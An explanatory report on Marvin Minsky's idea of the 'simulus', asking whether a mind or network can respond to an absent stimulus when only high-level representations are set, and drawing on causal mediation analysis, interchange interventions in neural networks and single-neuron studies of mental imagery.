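# Can activating only high-level representations stand in for a stimulus?

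## Why would a mind imagine only the high-level effects of a stimulus?

A stimulus is anything that acts on the senses and causes a response, such as a face or a sound. People also respond to things that are absent. Someone can get angry at a rival who is nowhere near, or lose their appetite at the thought of a bad meal. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that a mind can put only its highest-level perceptual processes into the states that the real thing would cause, without rebuilding the sight or sound of it. The processes that depend on them will then react much as they would to the thing itself. Minsky called this a *simulus*, from "simulate" and "stimulus".

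Minsky's glossary in *The Society of Mind* defines a representation as a structure that can substitute for something else for a certain purpose, as a map can substitute for a city. A perceptual system builds many representations of the same scene. Low-level ones encode fine sensory detail, such as edges, positions and textures. High-level ones encode what is present, such as a person or a kitchen, and leave out most of that detail. *Feedforward* signals run from the senses towards high-level areas, and *feedback* signals run back towards the senses. A *downstream process* is any process that uses a representation as its input, such as a decision, an emotion, a movement or learning. An *as-if response* occurs when a downstream process responds to an absent stimulus as it would have responded to the stimulus itself. Minsky claims that high-level representations can be enough to cause one.

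### Anger at an absent rival

Minsky's example comes from his own experience. He was working on a technical theory and had started to fall asleep when he found himself imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to develop the same technique. He felt a flicker of angry frustration. For the moment it blocked the urge to sleep, and he got on with his work. None of what he imagined was true. As he admits in *Emotional Exploitation*, a draft section of his later book *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that retells the story, the man worked in another field entirely and was a close friend, though the two had recently argued. ("Professor Challenger" is a disguise, which Minsky took from Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The Lost World*.)

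Minsky explains the episode with the theory that gives *The Society of Mind* its name, in which a mind consists of many small processes, or *agents*, each simple enough to understand by itself. A group of agents that does a job together is an *agency*. The episode involves three agencies: Sleep, Anger, and Work, which keeps a person at a task. Work has no connection that shuts down Sleep or turns on Anger, but it can start the fantasy. The fantasy arouses Anger, and Anger inhibits Sleep. In the book's section on emotion, Minsky likens this to using a stick to reach something beyond one's grasp. The later draft adds an evolutionary reason for the missing connections. An animal that could switch off its hunger would risk starving, and one that could switch on its anger directly might spend most of its time fighting.

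Minsky's fantasy about Challenger made him angry, which is odd because he knew it was false. Part of his explanation is that most parts of a brain never deal with the outside world and receive only signals from a few other parts. If the agents that feed Anger are in the state that a scheming rival would cause, Anger may have no other input carrying the fact that Challenger works on something else.

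This doesn't yet explain what the fantasy consists of. Minsky begins with an easier case in his section on exploitation, by which he means one agency using another without any grasp of how it works. An agency called Thirst needs a cup. Find can locate objects and Get can reach for them, but Thirst cannot send Find a picture of a cup, because only the visual agency, See, holds information about what cups look like. Thirst can, however, activate one connection that puts See into its cup state (Minsky writes that See "hallucinates" a cup) and another that starts Find. He compares this to asking someone to pass the cup, where the speaker supplies only a word and the listener's memory supplies the rest. The scheme is crude, because Get will fetch the wrong object if something else has captured See at that moment, and will have nothing to fetch if no cup is in sight.

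### The argument from levels

With Challenger there was no one in sight. Minsky (1986), in *Stimulus vs. Simulus*, the next section of the book, considers the obvious explanation first: Anger might somehow construct an artificial picture for See to look at, detailed enough that no other agency could tell it from the real thing. He rejects this as far too expensive, and his reasons depend on a rough model of vision with six levels:

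1. Light excites sensors in the retina.
2. Other agents detect boundaries and textures.
3. Others describe regions, shapes and forms.
4. Structures in memory recognize familiar objects.
5. Further agents recognize how those objects stand in relation to one another.
6. The last level relates these arrangements to functions and goals.

A process inside the brain could in principle produce an illusion by acting at any of these levels. At the retina, it would have to arouse about a million sensors in the right pattern. But even in ordinary seeing, the highest-level vision agents receive only summaries that the levels in between have condensed from that pattern. So the process can skip the sensors and force those agents directly into whatever states the scene would have left them in. For the Challenger fantasy, Minsky needed only some sense of how Challenger's presence had once affected him, and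 none of the man's features.

This argument contains two claims. The first is that a high-level reproduction is quicker and needs less machinery than a detailed one. Minsky adds that a mind can combine parts of several simuli to imagine things it has never seen, or things that could not exist. The second is that any process that uses the high-level summary will respond to a reproduced summary as it would to a real one. The first claim does not establish the second, because a reproduction can be quick and simple to make and still lack effects that the stimulus would have.

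Minsky gives a further argument against internal pictures in *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities* (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*. Before any part of a mind could compute the correct value for every point of an imagined image, it would have to know precisely what the image was meant to show. That knowledge would itself be a high-level description, and Minsky asks why a mind that already has it would do the rest of the calculation. One possible answer is that drawing a picture from a description can reveal facts that the description leaves implicit, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether mental images work in that way.

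In the six-level model, no later stage can correct an error from an earlier one. Minsky had run into this problem in the 1960s, when he and his students built Builder, a robot with an electronic eye and a mechanical hand that could eventually look at an arch of toy blocks and make another like it. Builder processed images in similar stages and kept making mistakes, so the team had to add what the 2005 draft calls top-down paths, which are feedback in the sense given earlier. Minsky also quotes the psychologist Richard Gregory's estimate that some 80 percent of the fibers reaching the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eyes and the cortex, come down from the cortex, and only about 20 percent come from the retinas.

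Feedback makes the simulus less tidy than it first looks. If high levels send signals downwards, then forcing a high-level agent into a state may also stir the levels below it, and an imagined face may pick up some sensory detail whether or not any downstream process needs it. Meanwhile the eyes go on delivering the real scene, and its description competes with the imagined one. (Seer, an imagining machine that Minsky sketches in the same chapter, has special "suppressor bands" to hold the real description off.)

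### How a past state comes back

Something has to put the high-level agents into the right states. In 1986, Minsky said only that this would take "some suitable K-lines", a term from a theory of memory he had published several years earlier.

A K-line, short for "knowledge-line", is a wirelike structure that attaches to whichever agents are active when a person solves a problem, gets a good idea or has a memorable experience. Activating the K-line later arouses those same agents. *K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979) describes the result as a mental state that resembles the one that created the K-line, but is partial because it involves only a subset of the mind's agencies. On this view, remembering means putting parts of the mind back into the condition they were in before, rather than fetching a stored picture.

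*The Society of Mind*'s section on K-lines includes an analogy from Kenneth Haase, then a student at MIT. In it, you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, so every tool you use gets a red mark. The next time a bicycle breaks, you can take out all the red tools at once. If you use a different color for each kind of job, one tool may end up with several colors, just as one agent may belong to many K-lines.

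Nothing described so far limits the revived state to a high level. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the polyneme, a type of K-line that sets states in several agencies at once. An apple polyneme invokes properties in the agencies for color, shape and taste, and also brings to mind less sensory facts, such as what apples cost and where to find them. The resulting state is much more sensory than the bare summary Minsky wanted for Challenger.

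Minsky addresses this with his idea of *level-bands*. He proposes that a K-line connects strongly to agents at one level of detail and more weakly to those at the levels above and below. In his example, someone hears "Jack is flying his kite." If the kites they have seen were mostly red and diamond-shaped, they will assume that Jack's is too, because the kite K-line weakly arouses the agents for red and for diamond shapes. If they then hear that the kite is green, they drop the red at once, because the strongly active green agents suppress the weakly active red ones. Minsky calls such weakly aroused memories default assumptions, which persist only as long as nothing conflicts with them.

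Minsky does not apply level-bands to the Challenger story, but they apply fairly directly. A K-line formed during a quarrel could have firm connections to the agents for a rival and a threat, and loose ones to the agents for the rival's tie or the color of his office. Activating it would restore the threat reliably, while the tie might come back faintly or wrongly without affecting Anger. Since the fantasy concerned an event that never took place, Minsky's mind would also have had to combine the revived state with some representation of his unfinished theory. His remark about combining parts of several simuli allows for this, though he does not explain how they are combined.

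### Three ways to change an arch

In the 2005 draft, Minsky again argues for high levels, this time with an example simple enough to check. He starts with an arch of three rectangular blocks, one lying across two uprights. He then asks at which level a program or a mind could best change the imagined arch to one with a triangular block on top.

A mind that imagined a stimulus by changing the picture itself would have to alter thousands of pixels and to recompute the whole image whenever the imagined point of view shifted.

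The system could instead work at the middle level, where it describes the scene as a set of regions, and rename the top block's front face from "rectangle" to "triangle". This small change breaks the description, because the triangle's edges will not fit the edges of the neighboring regions. Suppose the front face shared its upper edge with the top of the block and its right-hand edge with the block's side. Once the face is a triangle, it has three edges instead of four, but the entries for the top and the side still include borders with the rectangle's edges. A working system would have to find and repair every such entry. Minsky thinks that people run into the same trouble. A speaker called "Visualizer" in the draft tries to picture a triangle and gets glowing streaks whose ends do not quite meet. When he pushes one line into place, it slides off at a speed he cannot control. Minsky interprets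 this as changing parts of a description without maintaining the relations between them.

At the highest level, the system has something like the sentence "a rectangular block supported by two upright blocks", and it needs to change only one word. Builder stored such descriptions as *semantic networks*, in which labeled links connect the parts of a thing, and Minsky reports that it could "imagine" the new arch by changing a single link. The description leaves out the viewer's position and which faces are visible, so it holds from every angle and contains no edges that could mismatch.

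Changing one link is easy partly because the system has already built the structures that give each symbol its details and meaning. Minsky concedes that the symbols are useless unless they connect to these structures. "Triangular" has to lead to what the system knows about triangular blocks, or no downstream process could use the edited arch. Working at a high level also doesn't guarantee a sensible result. The same edit could lay a puddle of water across the two uprights, and no other link would need to change. A high-level description has fewer relations that a change could violate, which makes it easier to invent things but harder to tell what would really happen.

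### Two definitions, and a cat

Minsky's definitions of "simulus" differ in scope. In 1986 he defined it as "a reproduction of only the higher-level effects of a stimulus", and in the 2005 draft as "a counterfeit perception caused by changing a mental representation". The later definition is not limited to higher-level effects, so it would cover both the one-link change to the arch and an imagined arch built pixel by pixel. In the same passage, Minsky allows that some chefs may imagine new tastes by changing their lower-level sensory states, though he thinks smaller changes at higher levels might work as well.

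The earlier definition is more interesting because it implies that the lower levels are dispensable, so this report uses *simulus* in the 1986 sense from here on. The 1986 glossary also calls a simulus an "illusion" that a thing is present. Minsky's own example hardly fits that description if an illusion means being deceived. He was angry at Challenger, but nothing in the story suggests that he believed Challenger was in the room. Whether an as-if response occurs is a separate question from whether it comes with any experience of presence.

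Both texts are fairly consistent about how little a simulus can contain. The 1986 section describes a person who recalls almost no details of a thing but grasps its most important structure and has a sense of its presence. The draft suggests that a sneer on an enemy's face, without any other facial features, might be enough to evoke anger. It also describes a drama critic who clearly remembers how a play made him feel but nothing of what it was about.

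Many people will say that they don't imagine things this way. In the draft, the Visualizer says that when he thinks of his cat, he can picture every hair. Minsky replies that the first version of the imagined cat may have only a "furry texture", and that the mind adds the hairs when the person zooms in on them. If this happens fast enough, the person will not notice it and will believe that the hairs were there all along. Minsky calls this the *immanence illusion*. When answers arrive before a person has asked the questions, it seems to the person that they were already aware of the answers. He thinks this applies to real scenes too, because people do not take in most fine details until some process in the mind requests them.

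The reply weakens the Visualizer's evidence, since a complete picture and a fast supply of details would feel the same from inside. For the same reason, introspection cannot support Minsky's view either. Even a sincere report of a detailed image could not refute him, so telling the two possibilities apart would require measuring how long the details take to arrive or looking at what the brain is doing in the meantime. The reply also weakens Minsky's position somewhat, because if a person can zoom in on the hairs, then imagination can produce fine detail on request, and while it does so the cat may be more than a simulus.

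### What Minsky left untested

Minsky acknowledged that these ideas were speculative. In the glossary entry on simulation, he wrote that nobody had yet simulated the book's theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough and partly because older computers could not run enough agents. Seventeen years later, Singh still found few attempts to implement much of the theory, which he attributed partly to the way Minsky scattered its mechanisms through the text. Minsky introduced his assumption of six levels of vision with the word "perhaps". The Challenger story is his recollection of a single drowsy moment, and he prefaced his account of it with an invitation to "make up a theory".

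Builder is the nearest thing to a test. It was a real program, and by Minsky's account it could represent an arch it had never seen by changing one link in a description. That supports the claim that imagining only the high-level effects takes less work. It is much weaker support for the claim that those effects are enough to stand in for the stimulus, because Builder had nothing like Anger, and Minsky does not report comparing what the robot did with an imagined arch to what it did with one in front of its camera. The Professor Challenger example depends most on the premise that Anger takes its input only from the top-level summary. Minsky offers reasons to think that most agents depend on signals from other agents, but he does not show which levels those signals come from. If Anger also responds to a raised voice or a sudden movement before any high-level agent has recognized a rival, a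 simulus would reproduce only part of the reaction that Challenger himself would have provoked.

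## When is setting the high-level representation enough?

An experiment could test the claim that a high-level summary is enough to arouse a process such as Anger, but only if the claim is precise enough to be falsified. Writing it as a chain of causes helps make it precise.

Suppose that a stimulus *x* causes a low-level representation *e*, which causes a high-level representation *o*, which causes a response *a*:

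x → e → o → a

When a rabbit sees a fox, *x* is the fox, *e* encodes the edges and movement of a reddish shape, *o* encodes the presence of a predator, and *a* is running away. A simulus sets *o* to the value a fox would have caused, without a fox present or any change to *e*. If Minsky's claim is right, the rabbit will run as readily as it would from a real fox.

### Screening off

The prediction holds if *o* *screens off* *x* from *a*. This means that the response depends on the stimulus only through *o*, so that fixing *o* fixes the response. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives his definition in terms of probabilities, where C screens off A from E if

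P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

Once C has occurred, whether A has also occurred makes no difference to the probability of E. In the entry's example, people who caught HIV through unprotected sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than people who caught it some other way. Reichenbach expected this pattern when A causes C, C causes E, and A affects E only through C.

We can't tell from a pattern in the probabilities what would happen if someone changed C directly. In an example from the same entry, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm. Low mercury predicts the storm, but pushing the mercury down would not cause one. A high-level representation could likewise be a reliable sign that the rabbit is about to run without having any influence on its legs. So the claim has to be about what happens when something *sets* the representation.

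Let x₀ stand for the absence of the fox, and oₓ for the value that *o* takes when the fox is there. If do(o = oₓ) stands for an intervention that sets *o* to that value, the claim is:

P(a | x₀, do(o = oₓ)) = P(a | x)

Screening off would make this true. When a real fox is in front of the rabbit, setting *o* to oₓ changes nothing, because *o* already has that value. If the fox can affect the response only through *o*, then removing the fox while holding *o* at oₓ changes nothing either, and the rabbit is as likely to run as it was at the start. This second step can fail if the fox also affects the response in some other way. The argument also assumes that whatever sets *o* has no effect of its own on the rabbit's running.

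### Two rabbits

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability that a rabbit flees, and let *e* and *o* both equal 1 when there is a fox and 0 when there isn't. The logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 0 for large negative numbers, and approaches 1 for large positive numbers.

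In the one-route rabbit, only the high-level representation affects flight:

p = s(7o − 5)

In the two-route rabbit, the low-level representation also has a connection of its own to flight:

p = s(4o + 3e − 5)

| Situation | o | e | One-route rabbit | Two-route rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Real fox | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| High level only | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
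| High level, with feedback to the low level | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| High level forced past its usual value | 1.75 | 0 | over 0.99 | 0.88 |

The rabbits behave like each other, both in an empty field and in front of a fox. Someone could watch them and record *o* for years without finding a difference, because *e* and *o* always rise and fall together. In both sets of records, *o* would seem to screen off the fox from the flight. The rabbits behave differently only when something sets *o* while *e* stays at zero. The one-route rabbit then runs as if from a real fox, and the two-route rabbit usually stays where it is.

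In the two-route rabbit, feedback can make up part of the shortfall. If setting *o* also raises *e* halfway, *p* rises to 0.62. This imitates the fox better, but the high level no longer produces the whole effect alone, and the result is not quite a simulus in Minsky's 1986 sense. We also couldn't infer feedback from the 0.62 alone, because a rabbit with no feedback and the formula p = s(5.5o + 1.5e − 5) would also give 0.62 for the high level alone and 0.88 for a real fox.

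Forcing *o* to 1.75 brings the two-route rabbit's response back to 0.88. But no fox raises *o* to 1.75, so the rabbit responds correctly from a state it would never otherwise be in.

### Withholding the drug and giving the aspirin

A simulus would measure what statisticians call the *indirect effect* in causal mediation analysis, which is the part of a cause's effect that goes through a *mediator*. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To find the effect that goes through aspirin, Pearl proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it. The resulting change is the indirect effect. The rabbit with a simulus is the same case, with the fox in place of the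 drug and *o* in place of the aspirin.

For the two-route rabbit, the indirect effect is 0.27 − 0.007, or about 0.26. The *direct effect* is measured by showing the rabbit a real fox while holding *o* at zero. The probability of flight is then 0.12, so the direct effect is about 0.11. The two effects add up to only 0.37, but a real fox raises the probability of flight by 0.87, so most of the rabbit's reaction needs both routes at once. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total in linear systems, but the logistic function is not linear.

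Evidence that a high-level area is necessary for a response is therefore weak evidence that activating that area would be sufficient. In the two-route rabbit, blocking *o* while a fox is in view lowers the probability of flight from 0.88 to 0.12. Switching on *o* by itself raises the probability by only about a third as much, so an experimenter who saw only the effect of blocking *o* could overestimate the effect of activating it.

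Pearl also points out that nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating them, and then they are no longer untreated. An experimenter who wants to give a rabbit the right value of *o* has a similar problem, because that value may differ between rabbits and from one day to the next.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Artificial neural networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can run the same network twice from the same starting point and record everything. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the *interchange intervention*. The network processes a "source" input and a "base" input. The researcher then replaces one internal state in the base run with the corresponding state from the source run and lets the rest of the computation continue. In a network version of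 the rabbit, the base would be the empty field and the source would be the fox. If flight depends only on *o*, copying *o* from the source run should make the base run end the same way the source run did.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one of their examples, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" about 3 percent of the time and "she" about 22 percent. When "man" replaces "nurse", the figures become about 32 and 2 percent. To measure how much of this shift passes through one component, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set the component to the value it has when the sentence contains "man".

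Attention heads carry information between words in a language model. In tests on sentences with one pronoun swapped for another, changing 10 of the 144 heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144. But even all 144 together might reproduce only part of the swapped pronoun's effect, so this result doesn't show that 10 heads could stand in for the pronoun.

An interchange intervention tests Minsky's claim more cleanly than a mind could by itself, because it copies the high-level representation exactly. Minsky's K-lines restore only part of an earlier state, and that part may be inaccurate. If an imagined fox fails to frighten the rabbit, the high-level representation may not be enough, or the rabbit may have reproduced it poorly, but an exact copy rules out the second explanation.

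### How a simulus can fail

Setting the high-level representation fails for the two-route rabbit because low-level signals bypass the high level. In the example those signals are missing, but they can also contradict the imposed state. An empty field might count as evidence against a fox, which we could represent by setting *e* to −1. With *o* still at 1, the probability of flight is then about 0.02, much lower than when *e* was zero. The same simulus might therefore work better when the subject's eyes are closed than when it is looking at a detailed scene.

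Other failures come from what the summary leaves out. If *o* encodes only that a predator is present, it can make a rabbit run but can't determine which way it runs. A fox on either side of the field puts *o* in the same state, but the rabbit should run in opposite directions in the two cases, so no process that uses *o* alone could get both right. If a rabbit runs the right way from a real fox, information about the fox's position must be reaching its legs by some route other than *o*.

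This dependence on detail can be a matter of degree. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, describes when a few upper-level variables can replace many lower-level ones in an explanation. They can do so when, once an intervention has fixed them, any further lower-level change consistent with them should leave the effect unchanged. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to partial cases, where some lower-level details still matter and others do not. For example, the color of the fox's coat may make no difference to the rabbit even though the fox's position does.

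For stimuli, finding that low-level variation doesn't matter once *o* is fixed doesn't show that low-level input is unnecessary. An experimenter could show a rabbit a hundred foxes of different sizes and colors and find that these differences have no effect with *o* fixed. But all hundred foxes moved and had edges, and the two-route rabbit may need some movement and some edges, of any kind.

### States that no stimulus produces

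An intervention can also produce the expected response in the wrong way. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods of changing a network's internal states and found that all three could push the states outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They note that some experiments multiply the strength of an internal feature by as much as 15, which makes a value of 1.75 modest by comparison.

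Researchers give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network sorts inputs into class A or class B, and one of its layers has three units. Inputs in class A activate either unit 1 or unit 2, inputs in class B activate none of the units, and no input activates unit 3. The researchers take a state that belongs to class B and add the average difference between A states and B states. The network then outputs "A", as they intended. But in one of the two cases they work through, only unit 3 is active, so the output comes from a pathway that no input in the example uses.

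Such a pathway can also have effects that appear only later. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal to their example, the altered state still gives class A until the signal rises above 0.75, when the answer flips to a third class, C. Without the alteration, no signal below 1 would produce C. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would have concluded that the intervention was harmless.

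One precaution is to set only values that occur in real runs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be the more natural restriction for neural networks, and interchange interventions satisfy it automatically because they copy values from real runs. It rules out setting *o* to 1.75 but still allows *o* = 1 together with *e* = 0, where each value is ordinary but the combination is not. Grant and colleagues prove a geometric version of this point. If the natural states fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the circle, up to about 1.41 times its radius from the center.

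Strictly speaking, every pure simulus is an unnatural state, because its high level indicates a fox and its low level indicates none. A simulus can still work, though. Grant and colleagues count a divergence as harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on later stages of processing, and the one-route rabbit ignores *e* completely. Whether the mismatch matters therefore depends on the wiring, which the experiment was meant to discover.

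### Timing and source

The equations for the two rabbits leave out time. A real fox might make *o* rise gradually as it gets closer and keep it high until the rabbit is safe. If a rabbit runs only when *o* has stayed high for half a second, a simulus that lasts a tenth of a second will do nothing, even if it sets *o* to exactly the right value. The simulus has to reproduce a sequence of values, and possibly their timing relative to other events, such as the snap of a twig.

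A system may also be able to detect that an activity came from inside. In the draft chapter on imagination, Minsky quotes an exercise from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 asked his readers to try to feel as if they were crooking a finger while keeping it straight. James thought the finger stays still because the person also has in mind that "it is not really moving." He claimed that without this thought, the finger moves effortlessly. On this account, a perfect copy of *o* could still fail to stand in for the stimulus, because imagining adds a signal that the stimulus would not have caused.

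It is sometimes useful for a simulus not to produce a movement. One of the "suppressor bands" in Minsky's imagining machine, Seer, stops the machine from carrying out an action while it is still imagining the result. A rabbit that ran every time it considered where foxes might be would eat very little. So if an imagined stimulus does not produce a movement, the high-level representation may still be adequate, and some other process may be holding the movement back.

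### Enough for which response?

So far we have considered only one of the rabbit's responses. A real fox would also speed up the rabbit's heart, make it turn its head, leave a memory, and perhaps keep it away from that field the next day. The high-level representation may screen off the fox from some of these responses but not others, so a claim that a simulus is "enough" must specify which responses it is enough for. The strongest claim, that a simulus can stand in for the stimulus, would require the whole set of responses to occur together.

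A single trained response is much easier to reproduce. An experimenter might train an animal to press a lever when it sees vertical stripes and do nothing when it sees horizontal ones, as in some of the studies that later stimulate neurons directly. The animal only has to decide whether to press the lever, and many different internal states could lead it to do so. Grant and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they call "behaviorally binary", where part of a network's state affects later processing only through whether it is positive or negative. In that case, faint, strong and bizarre states would all produce the same lever press if they had the same sign.

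Measures of success in neural networks have a similar limit. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps for which the network gives the same output as a simpler causal model of the task. This measure has the advantage of treating sufficiency as a matter of degree, but what counts as the same output depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026) makes explicit. A score of 100 percent for recognizing predators would not show whether the swaps also reproduced the direction of flight.

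Grant and colleagues found signs that it matters in practice whether an intervention leaves a network in a natural state. They trained a small network to sort artificial data into ten classes and compared two ways of finding which part of its internal state to swap. One method looked only for swaps that gave the right output, while the other looked for swaps that left the network in a state like its natural ones. Both gave the right output more than 99 percent of the time, but the states from the output-only method were over four times as far from the natural ones by the researchers' measure. When they tested such methods on classes not used in the fitting, accuracy tended to be lower when the states were farther from natural ones. The task was artificial and the network tiny, so the size of the effect may not carry over to brains or large models. Still, the study clearly shows that two interventions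 can work equally well on the response they were designed for and differ on others.

### Four questions for any experiment

These problems suggest four questions to ask of any experiment that seems to show a high-level representation standing in for a stimulus.

1. **Was the activated level really high?** Activity that begins inside a brain or a network may still encode edges, positions or textures. An experiment that reproduces a fox's outline from within, and makes the rabbit run, shows that the fox itself is unnecessary. It leaves open whether the rabbit could do without the outline.

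2. **Did the low levels fill in?** Feedback raised the two-route rabbit from 0.27 to 0.62. To rule this out, an experimenter has to record the low levels during the intervention or, better, hold them still and see whether the response survives.

3. **Was the response specific to the content?** A rabbit might run because something in its head has startled it. The natural control is to activate a different representation just as strongly, such as the one for another rabbit, and check that it does not also cause flight.

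4. **Did anyone compare it with the response to the real stimulus?** Setting *o* alone makes the two-route rabbit about forty times as likely to run as it would be in an empty field. A report that gave only this comparison would make the simulus look like a great success, when a real fox would have been more than three times as effective again. The comparison should also include more than one response where possible, and the state that produced them should be one that a real fox could have caused.

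## What does a brain reproduce when it imagines, and what does it leave out?

When people picture an absent friend, their brains have to produce a representation of the face without matching input from the eyes. Researchers call this *mental imagery*, meaning perception-like processing that isn't caused by a matching stimulus, whether or not the person experiences it as a picture. It is the closest everyday equivalent to Minsky's simulus. If imagining works as he described, high-level visual areas should enter much the same states as in perception, and low-level areas should contribute little.

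The evidence supports the first prediction fairly well. The second is harder to assess, and researchers were arguing about it before Minsky wrote *The Society of Mind*.

### Pictures or descriptions?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn began a long dispute about the form of mental images. Kosslyn argued that a mental image is like a picture, with parts that correspond to the parts of the object and are laid out in the same way. Pylyshyn argued that it is a description, in the same format as other thoughts. A picture of a cup beside a plate has to show how far apart they are, but a description can leave this out. Minsky's imagined arch was a description of this kind.

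Behavioral experiments did not settle the dispute. Kosslyn found that people take longer to shift their attention between two points on an imagined map when the points are farther apart, as they would on a real map. Pylyshyn replied that people know it takes longer to travel farther, and might reproduce the delay from that knowledge alone.

The early visual cortex seemed to offer a better test. It consists of V1, V2 and V3, at the back of the brain, and signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly through V1. Neighboring points in the visual field activate neighboring patches of V1, so when someone looks at the letter H, the active patches form a distorted H. If imagining an H produced the same shape, the brain would have something very like a picture. If imagining relied only on a description, there would be no obvious reason for V1 to be active.

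Several experiments found what Kosslyn had hoped for. *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex* describes one in which he and his colleagues found activity in V1 when people imagined stripes. Magnetic pulses aimed at V1 also made people worse at seeing and imagining. Senden and colleagues (2019), in *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex reveals tight topographic correspondence*, trained people to hold four letter shapes vividly in mind, then reconstructed the imagined letters from scans of early visual cortex. According to Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015), in *Mental Imagery*, a model based on location, orientation and fineness of detail could pick out which artwork a person was imagining from among thousands of images, though less accurately than when the person was looking at the artwork.

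These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that imagery is only a description. But a picture-like pattern in V1 could be a side effect that no other process uses. The best evidence here that V1 activity matters is that the magnetic pulses changed how well people performed.

Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, point out another weakness of brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen in small cubes of tissue called *voxels*, each containing a very large number of neurons. The scans would show seeing and imagining overlapping even if they used separate circuits in the same patch of cortex. To find out whether the same neurons take part in both, researchers have to record from the neurons themselves.

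### The same neurons, seeing and imagining

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (2026), Varun Wadia and colleagues used such electrodes to record from the ventral temporal cortex, a high-level area on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize objects. The Simons Foundation, which helped fund the work, reports that 16 patients looked at 500 pictures of things such as planes, animals and musical instruments, and then imagined some of them. The foundation reports recordings from nearly 1,000 neurons. The Public's Radio, in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*, gives more than 700 per patient, but that figure must be closer to the total.

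To compare seeing with imagining, the researchers first had to work out what each neuron encoded. They ran the pictures through AlexNet, an artificial network for recognizing images, and used its internal activity to describe every picture with 50 numbers. A neuron's firing rate *r* was then roughly a weighted sum of those numbers:

r = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀

Here *f₁* to *f₅₀* describe the picture, while *b* and the weights *w₁* to *w₅₀* are specific to the neuron. The weights define a direction, or *axis*, through the space of possible objects, and the neuron fires more for objects farther along it. Researchers therefore call this an *axis code*.

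Suppose a neuron's axis runs from round things to long thin ones. It would fire strongly for a pencil, almost as strongly for a baseball bat, and hardly at all for an orange. This neuron could not distinguish the pencil from the bat, but neurons with different axes could. Real axes can be fairly easy to interpret. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (Cao et al., 2026) reports one recording site where activity varied along a range from natural to artificial objects, and another where it followed how animate an object was. Participants only looked at pictures, so the study supports the axis code but doesn't test imagery.

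Wadia and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the neurons that responded to pictures used an axis code. When the patients imagined objects, about 40 percent of these axis-tuned neurons became active again and followed the same code. The researchers could use the code to reconstruct what a patient was imagining. Some of their mistakes had the same basic shape as the right answer, such as a different pair of headphones, or a pot in place of a teacup.

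This is good evidence that imagining puts a high-level area partly back into the state that seeing caused. In Caltech's *Imagine That*, Wadia describes the visual system "being put into the state that it was in" when the person first looked, which is almost how Minsky described a K-line. But the patients were recalling particular pictures they had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how the brain produces a state for something new. The source of the signal that reactivates the neurons is also unknown.

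The reactivated state contains more than Minsky thought he needed to imagine Challenger. Confusing a pot with a teacup suggests a representation of shape, and Fleming and Dijkstra note that a visual code explained the neurons' activity better than a code based on meaning. The ventral temporal cortex is high in the visual system, but it still encodes a good deal about how things look.

Other neurons encode something closer to a bare summary. *Spiking the Mind* (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026) describes a study from 2000 that recorded neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In that study, 88 percent of the selective neurons preferred the same thing, such as a particular person's face, whether the patient saw or imagined it. A later study found that some neurons in this region also responded to the written name. A neuron that fires for a person's photograph,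 the thought of them and their name encodes very little about light and edges. These recordings suggest that an imagining brain reproduces several kinds of high-level state, some much more sensory than others.

### How complete is the copy?

Fleming and Dijkstra think the 40 percent figure is probably a lower limit on the overlap between imagining and perceiving, since neurons fire irregularly and researchers can miss a weak response. The figure also doesn't mean that imagining reproduces 40 percent of a perception. The proportions depend on the sample, too. In his thesis, *How we imagine*, Wadia (2024) analyzed an earlier set of recordings from 12 patients. About 58 percent of the visually responsive neurons were axis-tuned, and about half of the neurons in the region reactivated during imagery.

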